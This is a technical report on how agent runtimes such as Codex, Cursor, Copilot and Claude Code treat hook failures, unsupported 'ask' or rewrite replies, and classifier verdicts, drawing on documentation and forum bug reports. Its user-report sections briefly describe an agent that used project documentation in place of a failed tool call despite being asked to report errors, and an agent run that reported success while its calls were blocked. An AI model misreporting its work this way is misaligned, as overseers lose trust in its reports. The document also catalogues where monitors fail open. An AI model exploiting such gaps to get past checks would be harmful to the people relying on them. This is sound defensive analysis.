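Codex fails open, according to independent guides. Vaughan (2026) writes in *Codex CLI Hooks* that the operation proceeds if the hook crashes, times out or returns invalid JSON. Three months later, Vaughan (2026) added in *Hook Gotchas* that Codex logs exit code 1 as a malfunction and runs the tool. Vaughan's explanation is that most people would prefer "a working agent with a broken hook" to a stuck one.

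These accounts are secondhand, and Codex has changed since. According to OpenAI's page of May 26, Codex skipped background hooks, but Vaughan (2026), in *Async Hooks and MCP Tool Hooks in Codex CLI v0.148.0*, reported in August that they worked. Codex most likely fails open in all the cases OpenAI leaves out, but a company that wants to rely on this or guard against it would have to test its own version.

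### How far to trust the documentation

Documentation shows what a vendor has committed to, and users can cite it in a bug report if the product behaves differently. It doesn't prove that the software behaves as described in every version and on every operating system. An entry of "not stated" is even weaker evidence, because the vendor may have chosen a behavior without documenting it or may never have considered the case.

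Cursor's hooks fail open by default, though its staff have called this the wrong default for security-focused hooks. They said so in *beforeShellExecution hook*, a thread on Cursor's forum, where they confirmed that a command had run after a hook returned invalid JSON. The documentation of September 4 still gives failing open as the default, with `failClosed` as the alternative.

Anthropic describes a simple test for `onFailure`, in which the user leaves the hook's script missing, asks for a harmless command such as `ls`, and checks that Claude Code blocks it. This confirms that the runtime detects a hook that can't run, but timeouts and truncated replies need separate tests.

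### Hooks that hide a monitor's failure

A runtime can fail closed only if it detects the failure. Many hooks are short scripts that pass the tool call to a monitor elsewhere and translate its response for the runtime. If the monitor fails, the script may still send the runtime a valid reply.

Cisco's *Fail modes* describes such a case in DefenseClaw, a security tool whose hook consults a separate program called a gateway. By default, the hook allows the call and logs a warning if the gateway returns malformed JSON, omits the action or sends an HTTP error in the 400s. Cisco recommends this default. The runtime presumably receives an ordinary reply from the hook, so `onFailure` and `failClosed` wouldn't apply.

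Cisco distinguishes these bad answers from a gateway that doesn't answer at all. A gateway may be unavailable because it is restarting, and Cisco considers a developer's tool that stops working worse than "a brief observability gap". Sites that disagree can turn on a separate setting that blocks calls during an outage. A nonsensical answer probably indicates a configuration error that "the operator should hear about loudly". That sounds like an argument for blocking the call, because a warning in a log is easy to miss. Cisco offers blocking as an option.

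The distinction is still useful because an outage often ends without anyone changing the configuration, whereas a gateway that returns unreadable replies will probably keep doing so until someone fixes it. Copilot's split between crashes and timeouts partly follows the same logic, but Copilot treats unreadable replies leniently.

Ordinary scripts can also hide failures. According to a reply in the Cursor forum thread *Hooks not firing. Cannot have guardrails*, denials were missing on Windows because a script couldn't parse Cursor's request and its error handler returned an allow.

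### When the runtime cannot read the hook's configuration

These rules apply only if the runtime has loaded the hook. If the hook's configuration is unreadable, the hook may never run, so there is no reply to parse and no failure to report when the agent makes a call.

GitHub describes this case in the most detail. When Copilot loads hooks from a file in a dedicated directory, it drops and logs malformed entries but keeps the valid ones. It rejects the whole file if the file isn't valid JSON or has the wrong overall structure. Copilot is stricter with hooks in a general settings file, where a single malformed entry makes it discard the entire set.

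Strict parsing of the configuration, rather than the reply, makes the result less safe here because the default is to fail open. A typo in a notification hook could disable the policy hook next to it, since the runtime rejects both and then runs without them. A more tolerant parser that drops only the bad entry preserves more of the checks, although it still loses the policy hook if the error is there.

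A hook's filter can also be unreadable. Copilot lets users limit a hook to certain tools with a regular expression, and it skips the hook if the expression is invalid. Claude Code instead runs the hook when it can't determine which commands a shell input would run, and therefore whether they match the filter. An unnecessary check takes a little time, but skipping a needed one may let through a command the user wanted to catch. Anthropic still calls the filter "best-effort" and recommends permission rules for a hard allow or deny.

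A hook can also stay inactive when its configuration is valid. In Claude Code, the filter `mcp__memory` matches none of the tools on an MCP server named "memory" because the runtime compares the filter with each tool's full name. A hook for Bash never runs on a Windows machine where Claude Code offers only PowerShell. Users can add packages of instructions called skills to Claude Code, and these can include their own hooks. If a skill exceeds the limit on hooks or filter text, Claude Code runs it without any of its hooks and records this in a debug log.

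OpenAI's Codex deliberately skips a new or changed hook until the user has reviewed and trusted it, unless an administrator manages the hook centrally. This prevents a downloaded project from running its own scripts unnoticed. But correcting a bug in a hook's definition also switches the hook off until someone approves the new version. Codex prints a warning at startup when hooks need review, which helps only if someone is there to read it.

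Cursor doesn't say what happens if its hook file is malformed. It says the editor reloads the file after every change, but according to a reply in *Hooks intermittently non-functional on Windows*, Cursor may miss edits during a session. Cursor's cloud agents ignore hooks stored in a user's home directory, so a check that works on a developer's laptop may be missing when the same agent runs in the cloud.

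`onFailure` and `failClosed` can't solve these problems, because each is part of the hook entry that the runtime failed to load or skipped. Claude Code, Cursor and Codex all let users list their hooks, so users can check whether one is missing. A listed hook may still have a filter that never matches, so the only sure way to know that it works is to see it stop a call it was supposed to stop.

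## What agent products do with decisions they can read but do not support

A hook can run, finish on time and print valid JSON, but still return a decision the runtime doesn't support. This happens when the format includes decisions the product hasn't implemented yet, or when someone wrote the script for a different product. The most common example is "ask", which leaves the user to decide on a tool call. Settings that block on failure may not catch this. Cursor's `failClosed`, for instance, covers crashes, timeouts and invalid JSON, and an "ask" is none of these.

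### The different treatments of "ask"

When a hook returns "ask", Claude Code prompts the user, unless Claude Code is in a mode that turns prompts into denials. The other three products vary in how they handle "ask", and Cursor's handling depends on the hook. The table includes Cursor's hook for subagents, which are agents that the main agent starts to handle part of a task.

| Product and hook | What happens after "ask" | Documentation as of |
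|---|---|---|
| Codex, before a tool call | Codex reports a failed hook run and continues the call | May 26 |
| Cursor, before any tool call (`preToolUse`) | Cursor accepts the value but does not enforce it | September 4 |
| Cursor, before a shell command or MCP call | Cursor lists it as a valid decision | September 4 |
| Cursor, before a subagent starts | Cursor treats it as "deny" | September 4 |
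| Copilot on the command line, if it can show a prompt | The user decides | November 25 |
| Copilot on the command line, in autopilot mode | Copilot denies the call | November 25 |
| Copilot in the cloud | Copilot denies the call | November 25 |

Suppose a hook detects that a command deletes files and returns "ask" so that the developer can review it first. According to OpenAI, Codex reports an error to the developer and continues the call, so the hook has the same effect on the call as if it had abstained.

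On May 11, when Codex hooks were still experimental, OpenAI also listed "allow" and rewritten commands among the replies that Codex could parse but didn't support. By May 26, OpenAI had removed both from the list but left "ask" on it. Failing open matters little for an unsupported "allow", because that reply isn't meant to stop the call, but for an unsupported "ask" it removes the human review that the reply was meant to trigger.

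Codex may have changed since May. Vaughan, citing a later edition of OpenAI's documentation, describes how version 0.148.0 handles denials and rewritten commands but doesn't mention "ask". He also reports that Codex silently ignores decisions from background hooks, which that version introduced, so even a valid "deny" from one has no effect. Vaughan's account isn't fully reliable as a guide to OpenAI's policy, since it describes hooks as off by default, while OpenAI described them as on by default in May.

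Codex has a second hook, `PermissionRequest`, which runs when Codex is about to ask the user for approval. If the hook returns no decision, the user gets the normal prompt, so the hook doesn't need an "ask" value. However, it doesn't run for commands that need no approval, so it can't add a prompt to them.

Cursor gives no reason for ignoring "ask" in one hook and treating it as "deny" in another. Even where "ask" is a valid decision, it hasn't always worked. From January 2026, users reported in the forum thread *Hook ASK output not stopping agent* that Cursor logged the decision as "ask" and then ran the shell command or MCP call without prompting the user. One user had written a hook to catch database commands that might delete data. Cursor staff traced the fault to a change between versions 2.2 and 2.3 and confirmed that "allow" and "deny" still worked. They advised using "deny" for critical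 operations, because "at least it blocks execution". A user still reported the problem in version 2.6.11. Cursor's September documentation lists "ask" for these hooks without a warning, which suggests, but doesn't prove, that the company has fixed the fault.

GitHub explains that Copilot's cloud agent treats "ask" as "deny" because no user is available to answer. The cloud agent's tools are pre-approved, so ignoring the "ask" would normally mean running the call. Copilot also treats "ask" as "deny" in autopilot mode, where it shows no prompt, and the denial lets the agent see that Copilot couldn't ask for confirmation. This autopilot rule is newer and does not appear in GitHub's August 26 version. The drawback of denying is that a hook that asks about every package installation, for example, would block all of them in the cloud, including those the developer would have approved.

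### When Copilot does not honor "allow" or "deny"

Copilot also has a `permissionRequest` hook, and an "allow" from it normally skips the permission prompt. But if the agent asks to leave its sandbox, Copilot ignores the "allow" and still asks the user. A "deny" still takes effect. GitHub calls leaving the sandbox "a privilege escalation the user must always confirm interactively". As with "ask" in the cloud, Copilot replaces a decision it won't carry out with a more cautious one.

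GitHub doesn't follow this approach everywhere. In its cloud agent, the `permissionRequest` hook either doesn't run or has no effect, so it can't deny a request. A team that moves a working `permissionRequest` check from its laptops to the cloud agent may lose it without seeing an error. GitHub tells users to put such checks in the `preToolUse` hook instead.

### Reserved fields and schemas that run ahead

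Codex is stricter about three fields in its `PermissionRequest` hook. OpenAI says that `updatedInput`, `updatedPermissions` and `interrupt` are reserved for future behavior and "fail closed today", but doesn't specify whether Codex denies the request or shows the user the normal prompt. Either would be more cautious than letting the call continue after an unsupported "ask".

An April 2026 message in *Commit Graph*, a mirror of Codex's development history, listed support for these fields as follow-up work. Failing closed in the meantime avoids the problem with unchecked fields that Allman described. If Codex ignored the reserved fields, scripts containing them would appear to work, but could behave differently once OpenAI gave the fields a meaning.

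OpenAI also warns that the schemas in Codex's main source code may include fields that the current release doesn't have, and tells developers to use the documentation as the reference for what a release does. A script can therefore send a reply that passes validation against the newest schema but asks for something the installed version can't do.

Released software can also accept a field without acting on it. Cursor's schema for the `sessionStart` hook accepts a `continue` field, but the session starts even if the hook sets it to false. Codex parses the same field for compatibility when a subagent starts, but starts the subagent anyway. Both replies would pass validation, because strict parsing checks whether a reply follows the format, but not whether the runtime implements everything in that format.

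### When an unsupported field limits an "allow"

Some hooks approve a call only after changing it. Cursor's documentation includes an example that replaces `npm install` with `npm ci`, which installs the exact package versions recorded in the project. In a format like Codex's, the important part of such a reply, shortened here, would be:

`{"permissionDecision": "allow", "updatedInput": {"command": "npm ci"}}`

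If a runtime honored a hook's "allow" but ignored the replacement command sent with it, it would approve the original command, which the hook had not approved. "Must understand" rules solve this problem in Internet protocols. The problem is more likely because products use different names for the replacement field, which is `updatedInput` in Codex, `updated_input` in Cursor and `modifiedArgs` in Copilot. A script that uses the wrong name could lose its rewrite while its "allow" still counts, unless the product translates the name or rejects the reply.

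Codex supports `updatedInput` before a tool call only together with "allow", and reports other combinations as errors. On May 11 it supported neither field, so the original command would have continued. The later version reduces this risk within Codex, but not when someone runs a script in another product.

GitHub Copilot discards some prompt rewrites. A hook can return a `modifiedPrompt` to replace what the user typed, but Copilot uses it only if the hook is a callback in an application built with GitHub's development kit. If the hook is a script or web service configured in a file, Copilot discards the replacement. A script that tries to remove a password from a prompt this way would leave the password in place.

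### Hooks written for another product

Vendors make it easy to reuse hooks across products. Anthropic's sample script for Claude Code returns its verdict in a field called `permissionDecision`, and Codex and Copilot use the same name. Copilot and Cursor can both load Claude Code's hooks. Copilot also translates its own tool names for hooks that use Claude Code's event names, so that `view` becomes `Read`. Codex sets environment variables beginning with `CLAUDE_` for existing plugin hooks. Snowflake's agent development kit also has a `PreToolUse` event with a filter for the Bash tool.

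This saves developers from writing the same check several times. But a product may run another product's script without supporting every reply the script can give. The script that returned "ask" for a file deletion would produce a prompt in Claude Code and a denial in Copilot's cloud agent. In Codex, as documented in May, the call would continue. A developer who checks only that the script runs, or that its "deny" works, would miss the difference.

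The same word in a hook's configuration can also mean different things in different products. In Cursor, a hook of type `prompt` sends the tool call to a language model, which judges whether it is acceptable. Codex, as of May, parses hooks of this type but skips them. In Copilot, a `prompt` hook submits text as if the user had typed it, and works only at the start of a session. A policy check written as a `prompt` hook for Cursor would therefore not check tool calls in Codex or Copilot. Cursor's cloud agents don't run it either, because they support only hooks that run commands.

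An adapter that translates between products needs a rule for decisions that have no equivalent in the target product. agent-hooks-bridge, an independent tool, runs one script with an option that names the product calling it. clash 0.6.2, a permission tool, contains code that converts "ask" into "proceed" when it replies to Codex. Given Codex's behavior as documented in May, the call would have continued after an "ask" anyway. But the conversion removes the unsupported value before Codex can report it, so the developer doesn't see an error message.

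OpenClaw, an agent platform that can run Codex, explicitly declines any approval request from Codex whose format it can't translate, rather than turning it into a general-purpose form. It also doesn't treat abstentions as approvals. According to OpenClaw's *Codex native permissions and elicitations*, a result with no decision "is not an allow", and Codex then uses its own approval process.

### When the hook does not recognize the request

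Hooks can also receive requests from the runtime that contain an unfamiliar value or lack an expected one. Cursor therefore advises that hooks that allow by default should deny an MCP call if its server name is missing or unexpected.

According to Cursor, a hook can't reliably identify a server by the command that started it, because the command can differ between installations due to relative paths or plugin locations, and a server reached over HTTP has no launch command. A hook that looks for a particular command could therefore fail to recognize the server it was meant to check, and allow the call.

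Cursor's advice to hook authors is stricter than its own handling of `preToolUse`, where it accepts an "ask" and doesn't enforce it.

### Ignoring, denying or rejecting

Ignoring an unsupported part of a decision is easiest to defend when that part only adds information, as under "must ignore" rules. Copilot ignores a replacement prompt that isn't text and logs a warning that names the field. GitHub says this avoids corrupting the session. Copilot also ignores unsupported verdict fields from the scripts and web services (hooks) that run when an agent finishes. GitHub says its other hooks are permissive in the same way, so Copilot probably ignores these fields before tool calls too.

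The argument for turning "ask" into "deny" is that nobody has approved the call, and Saltzer and Schroeder's principle is that access should depend on permission. GitHub makes this substitution when no user can answer, and Cursor's staff recommended it while their prompt was broken. But it turns a request for a second opinion into a refusal.

Rejecting the whole reply makes sense when the unsupported part could change the meaning of the rest. X.509 and JOSE require this for unsupported extensions that the sender marks as critical. In GitHub's development kit, the hook fails if a callback that runs when a subagent finishes returns an invalid decision or a "block" without a reason, even though Copilot tolerates similar mistakes from scripts.

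Rejecting a reply protects the user only if the runtime also blocks the call. According to OpenAI's documentation as of May, Codex continues the call after a reply with an unsupported field such as `suppressOutput`, with no exception listed for replies that also contain a "deny". Read literally, this means a field that only affects display could cancel a denial.

The table shows what each policy would do to the call, before any other permission rules apply.

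| Reply | Ignore the unsupported part | Reject the reply and continue | Deny, or reject the reply and block |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Ask" where the runtime cannot ask | Not blocked | Not blocked | Blocked |
| "Deny" with an unsupported display option | Blocked | Not blocked | Blocked |
| "Allow" with an unsupported rewrite | Original call allowed | Not blocked | Blocked |
| "Allow" with an unsupported display option | Allowed | Not blocked | Blocked |

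Ignoring the unsupported part gives the intended result in both rows with a display option, but it approves the wrong command when the unsupported part is a rewrite. Rejecting the reply and continuing is the only policy that discards a clear denial. The policy in the last column is the safest for all four replies, but it blocks a call the monitor had approved if the reply includes an unsupported display option.

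## What users have reported about hooks failing open and failing closed

Bug reports show how hooks behave in real use, which documentation can't. Many of the most detailed reports are on Cursor's public forum, where staff often reply. Users there have complained that actions went ahead even though a hook denied them, and that agents couldn't act because a hook broke. Cursor's `failClosed` setting would have stopped only some of the unwanted actions, and in one case it locked a user out.

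### A denial that Cursor could not read

In *beforeShellExecution hook*, a user of Cursor 2.5.17 on macOS describes a hook meant to deny a certain kind of shell command. It blocked a simple command, but when the agent combined the forbidden action with other text in a longer command, Cursor ran it without warning.

The hook had recognized the longer command and returned a denial. But it copied the unescaped command into its explanation, which made the JSON invalid, so Cursor discarded the denial along with the explanation.

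The user wanted Cursor to deny the command, or at least ask, and to warn that the hook's output was invalid. A staff member confirmed the behavior, passed the report to the team and recommended the user's workaround of building the reply with `jq`.

This is the clearest report of a fail-open default losing a correct decision. The wrong characters in a command were enough to cause the failure, without an attacker. A quick test can miss this problem because people tend to test a hook with a short command, and here the hook could block only the short command.

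### A harmless reply that began to block

A few months later, a user who called Cursor "unusable" reported the opposite problem in *Hooks no longer accept null and failed closed*. Cursor 3.4.17, in a build from May 13, 2026, no longer accepted the user's `null` replies as permission. Staff called the change a bug and said that `null` should count as empty output. They suggested returning an empty object, `{}`, until a fix arrived.

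It's debatable whether `null` should count as an abstention. `null` is JSON's usual way to express that there is no value, and a hook that prints nothing is already abstaining. However, a hook's reply is normally an object with named fields, which `null` isn't, and `null` can also result from a mistake. In Python, a function that ends without returning anything produces `null` when the program converts its result to JSON, so a script whose author forgot to return the denial would print the same reply as one that was abstaining.

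Either reading would have worked if Cursor had documented it and kept to it. Instead, the user's hook came to depend on undocumented leniency, which is how protocol decay begins. The staff reply also blurs approving and abstaining by describing `{}` as a signal for "allow" and, in brackets, as "no opinion".

The user doesn't mention whether `failClosed` was on. If it was off, version 3.4.17 was stricter than Cursor's documented default.

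### Hooks that ran but seemed not to

Several users reported that Cursor never started their hooks, but staff then found that Cursor had started them. *Hooks not firing. Cannot have guardrails*, from August 2026, describes three hooks that were meant to keep the agent out of a folder. The agent read files there even though the user had set `failClosed` on all three. When the user ran the same script by hand, it returned a denial, so the user concluded that Cursor had never called it.

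The script had in fact run. On Windows, Cursor's request to the hook began with a byte order mark, an invisible character that some programs put at the start of a text. The script's JSON parser rejected the request, and its error handler allowed the call. The input in the manual test didn't have the mark. After the user changed the script to remove the mark before parsing, the hook blocked the agent.

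Another developer had already traced the problem in *On Windows, Cursor’s hook stdin JSON payload includes a UTF-8 BOM*, after suspecting that subagents were bypassing the hook. Staff blamed the way PowerShell passes text to other programs and noted that the example in Cursor's hook documentation had the same problem. They also recommended `failClosed`, but that can't help when the script catches the error and prints a valid reply such as `{}`.

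The hook failed open because it parsed strictly and allowed the action when parsing failed. Bray's JSON standard lets a parser ignore a byte order mark, so a more tolerant parser would have preserved the check. A strict parser would also have been safe if the error handler had returned a denial.

*Hooks intermittently non-functional on Windows* describes two faults that a user hit at once in March 2026. All hooks stopped working after an edit to their configuration, and a file write went through even though its hook had `failClosed` set. Four restarts didn't help. Starting the scripts through Windows' command interpreter helped, but they still printed nothing because Cursor had sent the project path in a Unix format they couldn't use. Cursor's log showed successful runs with exit code 0 and empty output. The user fixed this by converting the paths.

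The dispute in *Cursor-agent CLI never invokes hooks.json on Linux (2026.08.11)*, over whether the hooks ran at all, is harder to settle. The user had added a logging command to each hook, but no log file appeared on Linux, although the same version worked on macOS. Staff found that the hooks had started and then failed. Some ended with code 127 because a command was missing, and others exited normally without the expected output. Cursor's command-line program did not show the user these failures. Staff suggested that the log file might be in a different environment from the one the user had checked, and asked for more details.

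### Hooks the product apparently never called

A fail-closed setting does nothing if the runtime never calls the hook. *Plugin-defined preToolUse hooks (hooks.json) do not fire* reports that in version 1.0.18 of Copilot's command-line program, hooks from two installed plugins never ran, although the plugins' skills worked. Part of the evidence is that the script returned a denial when run by hand, but the same kind of test misled the Cursor user on Windows. So the report is good evidence that the commands went unchecked, but weaker evidence about why.

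*Do Antigravity IDE / 2.0 actually execute plugin hooks* compared three versions of Antigravity, Google's coding agent, in August 2026. The command-line program called the hook before every tool call and blocked the calls that the hook denied. The two desktop applications recorded no hook calls under the same configuration, and a second test on another day gave the same result.

Moving an agent to the cloud can also remove a check. In *Project-level hooks and root-level hooks no longer work in Cloud Agents*, a user found that Cursor's cloud agents ignored hooks that worked locally. Staff said it looked like a bug and suggested running the agent locally until they fixed it.

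### Denials that had no effect

In some reports, the hook ran and denied an action, but the agent took it anyway. *Hooks returning deny do not seem to block tool execution* describes a test in March 2026 with a hook that denied every file read. Cursor's log recorded a valid response, but the agent still read the file. Staff said this was a known bug that affected file reads. They suggested using a file that lists what the agent may not see, but that list doesn't cover files outside the project, which the user wanted to protect.

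cy_c, in *`subagentStart` Hook Deny Is Not Enforced*, reported a similar fault with a hook that was supposed to stop certain subagents from starting. The hook had `failClosed` set, but that setting concerns hooks that fail, and this one had returned a decision. Staff reproduced the problem and suggested checking the subagent's model in a `preToolUse` hook instead.

Patchwork's *Security Advisory* (2026) describes a denial that had no effect on Claude Code because it was in the wrong format. Patchwork is a tool that enforces a user's policies through Claude Code hooks. It expressed a denial as `"allow": false`, but Claude Code expects a field called `permissionDecision` inside another object. Claude Code ignored the unfamiliar fields, treated the reply as neither allowing nor denying the call, and continued with the call.

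Every denial Patchwork had issued this way since introducing its hooks in February 2026 had no effect, including denials of attempts to read passwords and delete files. Patchwork had a fail-closed rule for internal errors, but it sent those denials in the same wrong format. Its audit log listed the actions as denied. On April 16, someone reviewing the log noticed a call marked "denied" and, one second later, "completed".

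Patchwork's tests had covered its policies and its output, but not whether Claude Code stopped after a denial. If the runtime had reported an error when a reply contained no field it recognized, the first denial would have exposed the mistake.

### Broken hooks that blocked everything

A broken hook can still block work when the default is to fail open. In August 2026, *Cursor-agent (Windows): imported Claude Code hooks are composed as PowerShell* reported that Cursor's command-line agent could read and reason but couldn't edit a file or run a command. The user had no Cursor hooks, so Cursor had loaded the ones written for Claude Code. It wrapped each hook in PowerShell code and then ran it in Bash, which stopped with a syntax error and exit code 2. Cursor treats exit code 2 as a denial, so it rejected every call.

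The agent still finished with exit code 0 and reported success. The same developer's *Two days tracing a silent deny* explains that the first visible symptom came when the next step of an automated process found no changes to save. The rejections appeared only in the agent's raw event log. They included an instruction not to suggest workarounds, which made the model less likely to mention the problem.

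Staff reproduced the fault on the day of the report, August 12, and pointed to settings that Git Bash leaves in the environment. The developer then tested these separately. The agent had no blocked calls in a clean environment, five when the developer added one variable that Git Bash sets, and none when Git Bash was available without that variable. This explained why the agent worked when started from PowerShell and failed when started from Git Bash.

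A second user confirmed the problem on August 19 with a different hook, even in planning mode, where the agent isn't supposed to change anything. When the agent couldn't list a directory, it used a description from the project's documentation instead. It admitted this, but the user had explicitly asked it to report tool errors.

*Agent Shell hard-locks*, from July 2026, describes hooks failing closed with `failClosed`. An internal Cursor error prevented hooks from starting, so Cursor blocked all shell commands until the user reloaded the window or the error cleared by itself. File edits and MCP tools still worked. One log contained the error 163 times. Staff found two causes, one at startup and another when an agent's tab moved to an empty window.

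The user objected to Cursor treating its own failure as a denial, but kept the setting on because "the guard is the point". Staff agreed that Cursor should recover from such failures. They later fixed both causes, though a hook that Cursor can't start still blocks the command. Blocking seems defensible, since nothing has checked the command, but Cursor could retry the hook first.

### How the reports ended

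| Problem | Effect on the action | Last known status |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid JSON in a denial, Cursor | Went ahead | Staff passed it to the team and gave no date for a fix |
| `null` reply, Cursor | Blocked | Staff confirmed a bug |
| Byte order mark, Cursor on Windows | Went ahead | Staff confirmed a bug and gave no date for a fix |
| Hooks stop after an edit, Cursor on Windows | Went ahead | User found workarounds, and the forum closed the thread automatically |
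| Hooks fail after starting, Cursor on Linux | Not checked | Staff asked for logs |
| Plugin hooks do not run, Copilot | Went ahead | Open in April 2026 |
| Denied file reads, Cursor | Went ahead | Staff called it a known bug and gave no date for a fix |
| Denials in the wrong format, Patchwork | Went ahead | Fixed in version 0.6.4 |
| PowerShell code run in Bash, Cursor on Windows | Blocked | Staff reproduced it, with no fix announced by October 2026 |
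| Hook cannot start, Cursor with `failClosed` | Blocked | Staff fixed both causes |

A forum thread may not show whether a fault remains. The vendor may fix it without posting there, and Cursor's forum automatically closes inactive threads, even if the fault hasn't been fixed.

### Who files reports, and what they miss

A report that staff have reproduced is good evidence that a failure happened in a particular version. It can't show how often hooks fail, because nobody knows how many calls the hooks checked without trouble. Theory Delta's *Claude Code hooks fire unreliably* (2026), an independent list of faults, refers to a "documented, confirmed probability" that a hook won't run, but gives no overall rate. It is more useful as a guide to individual issues, some of which it lists as closed because Anthropic didn't plan to act on them.

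The people who file detailed reports also aren't typical users. One wanted agents to work overnight, and another ran Cursor inside an automated process. A third, who was building automations, complained in *Unstable Cursor Hooks* (June 2026) that hooks stopped working from version to version. People like this write their own checks, keep logs and notice when something is missing. They probably have more unusual configurations, which may make their hooks fail more often than other people's.

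Failures that let actions through are probably underreported compared with failures that block them, because, as Saltzer and Schroeder argued, they are harder to notice. The Patchwork fault, for example, lasted about two months and was found through a log review. But a developer who was looking for the Windows denials still took two days to trace them, because the agent had reported success.

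## Measurements of model-written verdicts and of denying by default

Most of the hooks in these user reports were scripts. A language model used as a monitor is less predictable, because it writes its verdict as text and may return valid JSON on one call and a paragraph of advice on the next. When Claude Code's built-in model check gives no usable verdict, Claude Code usually denies the action. Recent studies show that models often break a format specified only in the prompt. Constraining their output prevents many of these format errors, but it doesn't prevent wrong verdicts.

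### How a written verdict goes wrong

Suppose a runtime asks a model to judge the command `npm test` and reply with a JSON object containing either "allow" or "deny". If the model reaches its output limit or the connection drops, the reply may be cut off before the closing brace. The model may also put a sentence before the object, wrap the object in a Markdown code fence, or use a different word, such as "safe".

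A shorter verdict leaves less room for such errors. A one-word verdict can't be missing a bracket, for example, though it can still be the wrong word. In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model, the classifier, reviews actions in place of the user. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the classifier first writes a single token, "yes" to block the action or "no" to allow it. It reasons about the action at length and decides again only if the first answer was "yes".

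Many people now depend on these verdicts. Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans from August 14 (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes which actions the classifier checks. The user's own rules apply first. Reads and most edits in the working directory skip the classifier, but most shell commands go to it. A rule that allows exactly `npm test` still applies in auto mode, but broader rules, such as one that allows every Python command, are suspended.

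### When auto mode gets no verdict

The table shows what auto mode did when it had no verdict, as of November 28, 2026, according to Anthropic. In the last row, Anthropic's server reviews the action, so Claude Code doesn't send its own request to the classifier.

| Why there is no verdict | What happens to the action |
|---|---|
| The classifier model is overloaded, unreachable or too slow | It doesn't run, and the agent usually tries again |
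| The classifier's reply doesn't parse | It doesn't run, and a second attempt usually succeeds |
| A separate safety check refuses the classifier's request | Claude Code denies it and tells the agent not to retry |
| The conversation is too long to check, and Claude Code can't shorten it | The user gets a prompt, or the action doesn't run if nobody can answer |
| Server-side review returns no verdict | Claude Code denies it, and stops the turn after ten such responses in a row |

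Auto mode therefore fails closed in almost every case, while most script and HTTP hook failures in Claude Code don't block a call by default. The difference makes sense if Anthropic knows its classifier is a safety check but can't know whether a user's hook is one. According to Anthropic's *Error reference* in May, an unreadable reply produced a message that auto mode "could not evaluate this action and is blocking it for safety".

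Anthropic has since changed how Claude Code explains these denials to the agent. Before version 2.1.225, when the separate safety check refused the classifier's request, the agent received the same message as after a real block. The refusal also counted toward the three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, that pause auto mode. Now Claude Code tells the agent that nobody has judged the action unsafe and that it should continue with other tasks.

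The user may notice less when the classifier's reply doesn't parse. As of September, Anthropic said Claude Code shows no notification in that case and doesn't add the action to its list of recent denials. It does show a dim line under the tool call to indicate that the check had no usable answer. Teams that want a record can use a `PermissionDenied` hook, which Anthropic says also runs after denials without a verdict. The hook can normally tell the agent that it may retry, but Claude Code ignores that reply when there was no verdict.

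Failing closed has also caused problems. Before version 2.1.216, an expired login made every request to the classifier fail, so auto mode denied every action it checked until Claude Code refreshed the login. Before version 2.1.280, server-side review denied one action after another without stopping the turn. An agent working overnight could have spent hours on denied calls. Stopping the turn after ten responses without a verdict limits this waste and gives the user a reason to look for the cause, such as a company gateway that cuts responses short.

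Auto mode also denies a call if a hook changed its input after the server reviewed it, because the verdict, though valid, applied to a different command. Node-SAML's flaw likewise came from a difference between what a program checked and what it used. Claude Code avoids this problem by having the agent resubmit the call for review.

Auto mode does continue without a review in one case. When a subagent finishes, the classifier reviews everything the subagent did. If the separate safety check refuses the review request, Claude Code still passes on the subagent's results, with a warning to treat them as untrusted. The subagent's actions have already happened, so withholding the results wouldn't undo them.

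### Prompt-based hooks

Users can also write their own model check as a prompt-based hook, in which they describe a rule in ordinary language and a model applies it. In Claude Code, the model must reply with JSON like this invented example:

`{"ok": false, "reason": "Deletes files outside the project"}`

Cursor uses the same two fields as Claude Code but makes the reason optional, whereas Claude Code requires one whenever `ok` is false. Neither format has a value for "ask" or for an abstention. A model that is unsure about a command has to choose true or false, so the runtime can't distinguish its guess from a confident verdict.

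A program can misread even a true-or-false field. If a model writes "false" in quotation marks, the value is text, and JavaScript counts any non-empty text as true. A program that checks only whether the value counts as true would read this denial as approval. The miniOrange sign-in plugin made this type of mistake with an error code. A strict parser would reject the model's reply because the format requires true or false, not text.

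In Claude Code, the effect of a valid denial depends on which hook it comes from. Before a tool call, `ok: false` blocks the call. It also ends the agent's turn, unless the user sets `continueOnBlock` to return the reason to the agent. In a `PermissionRequest` hook, `ok: false` has no effect, and Anthropic tells users to write a script instead.

Claude Code also has experimental agent hooks, which start a subagent that can read files and search the code for up to 50 turns before it answers. This gives the monitor more evidence, but its default time limit is only 60 seconds.

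Claude Code's `onFailure` doesn't cover prompt-based hooks, so their users have less control over failures than users of scripts. Cursor lists `failClosed` among the options for hooks in general, but doesn't mention the case where the model returns valid JSON without `ok`.

### How often models break a required format

Verma (2026), in *Why Does Structured Output Fail?*, measured how often models break an output format specified only by a schema in the prompt. Nine OpenAI and Anthropic models answered general-knowledge questions from HotpotQA and questions about company finances from FinanceBench. Each answer took three steps, each with its own schema. If a reply broke the schema, the program showed the model the error and let it try up to three more times.

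Of 3,997 attempts, 1,126 (28%) failed. Models that failed often made more attempts and so counted for more, which means 28% isn't a typical failure rate. Models differed widely on HotpotQA, where a run with no failures took three attempts: Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 3.04 and Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 7.96. Since a run could contain at most three valid replies, more than 60% of Haiku's attempts must have failed.

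Markdown fences were the most common failure, with 681 cases. Models also wrote prose before the JSON, returned the schema instead of an answer, and used values outside a permitted list. No failure fell into Verma's category for missing fields.

A runtime could remove the fence and parse what is left, but only 48.0% of the fenced replies in Verma's data were then valid. Most of the others contained text that was too long. The parse error had mentioned only the fence, so a model that removed the fence could fail again on an error it hadn't been told about. A monitor could have the same problem if its schema limits the length of a reason, because a clear denial with a long explanation would be invalid.

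Some errors in a model's verdict wouldn't show up in this study. Verma's validator converted values to the right type where it could and ignored extra fields, so it might accept the text "false" where a stricter parser would reject it. The schemas were also more demanding than a typical verdict, with identifiers that had to follow a pattern and several fields that had to agree. One GPT-5.6 model wrote `888_7th_avenue` as the identifier for a street address, which broke a rule that identifiers start with a letter. A verdict with two fields avoids most of these schema errors, but a model can still put a code fence around it, as it can with any JSON object.

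### What constrained decoding can and cannot guarantee

Constrained decoding prevents formatting errors while the model is writing. A model scores each possible next token, and the decoder normally chooses from all of them. Constrained decoding first excludes every token that would break the schema. Outlines, an early tool of this kind, turns the schema into a finite-state machine that tracks which tokens may come next. The same type of machine is enough to recognize a three-word decision.

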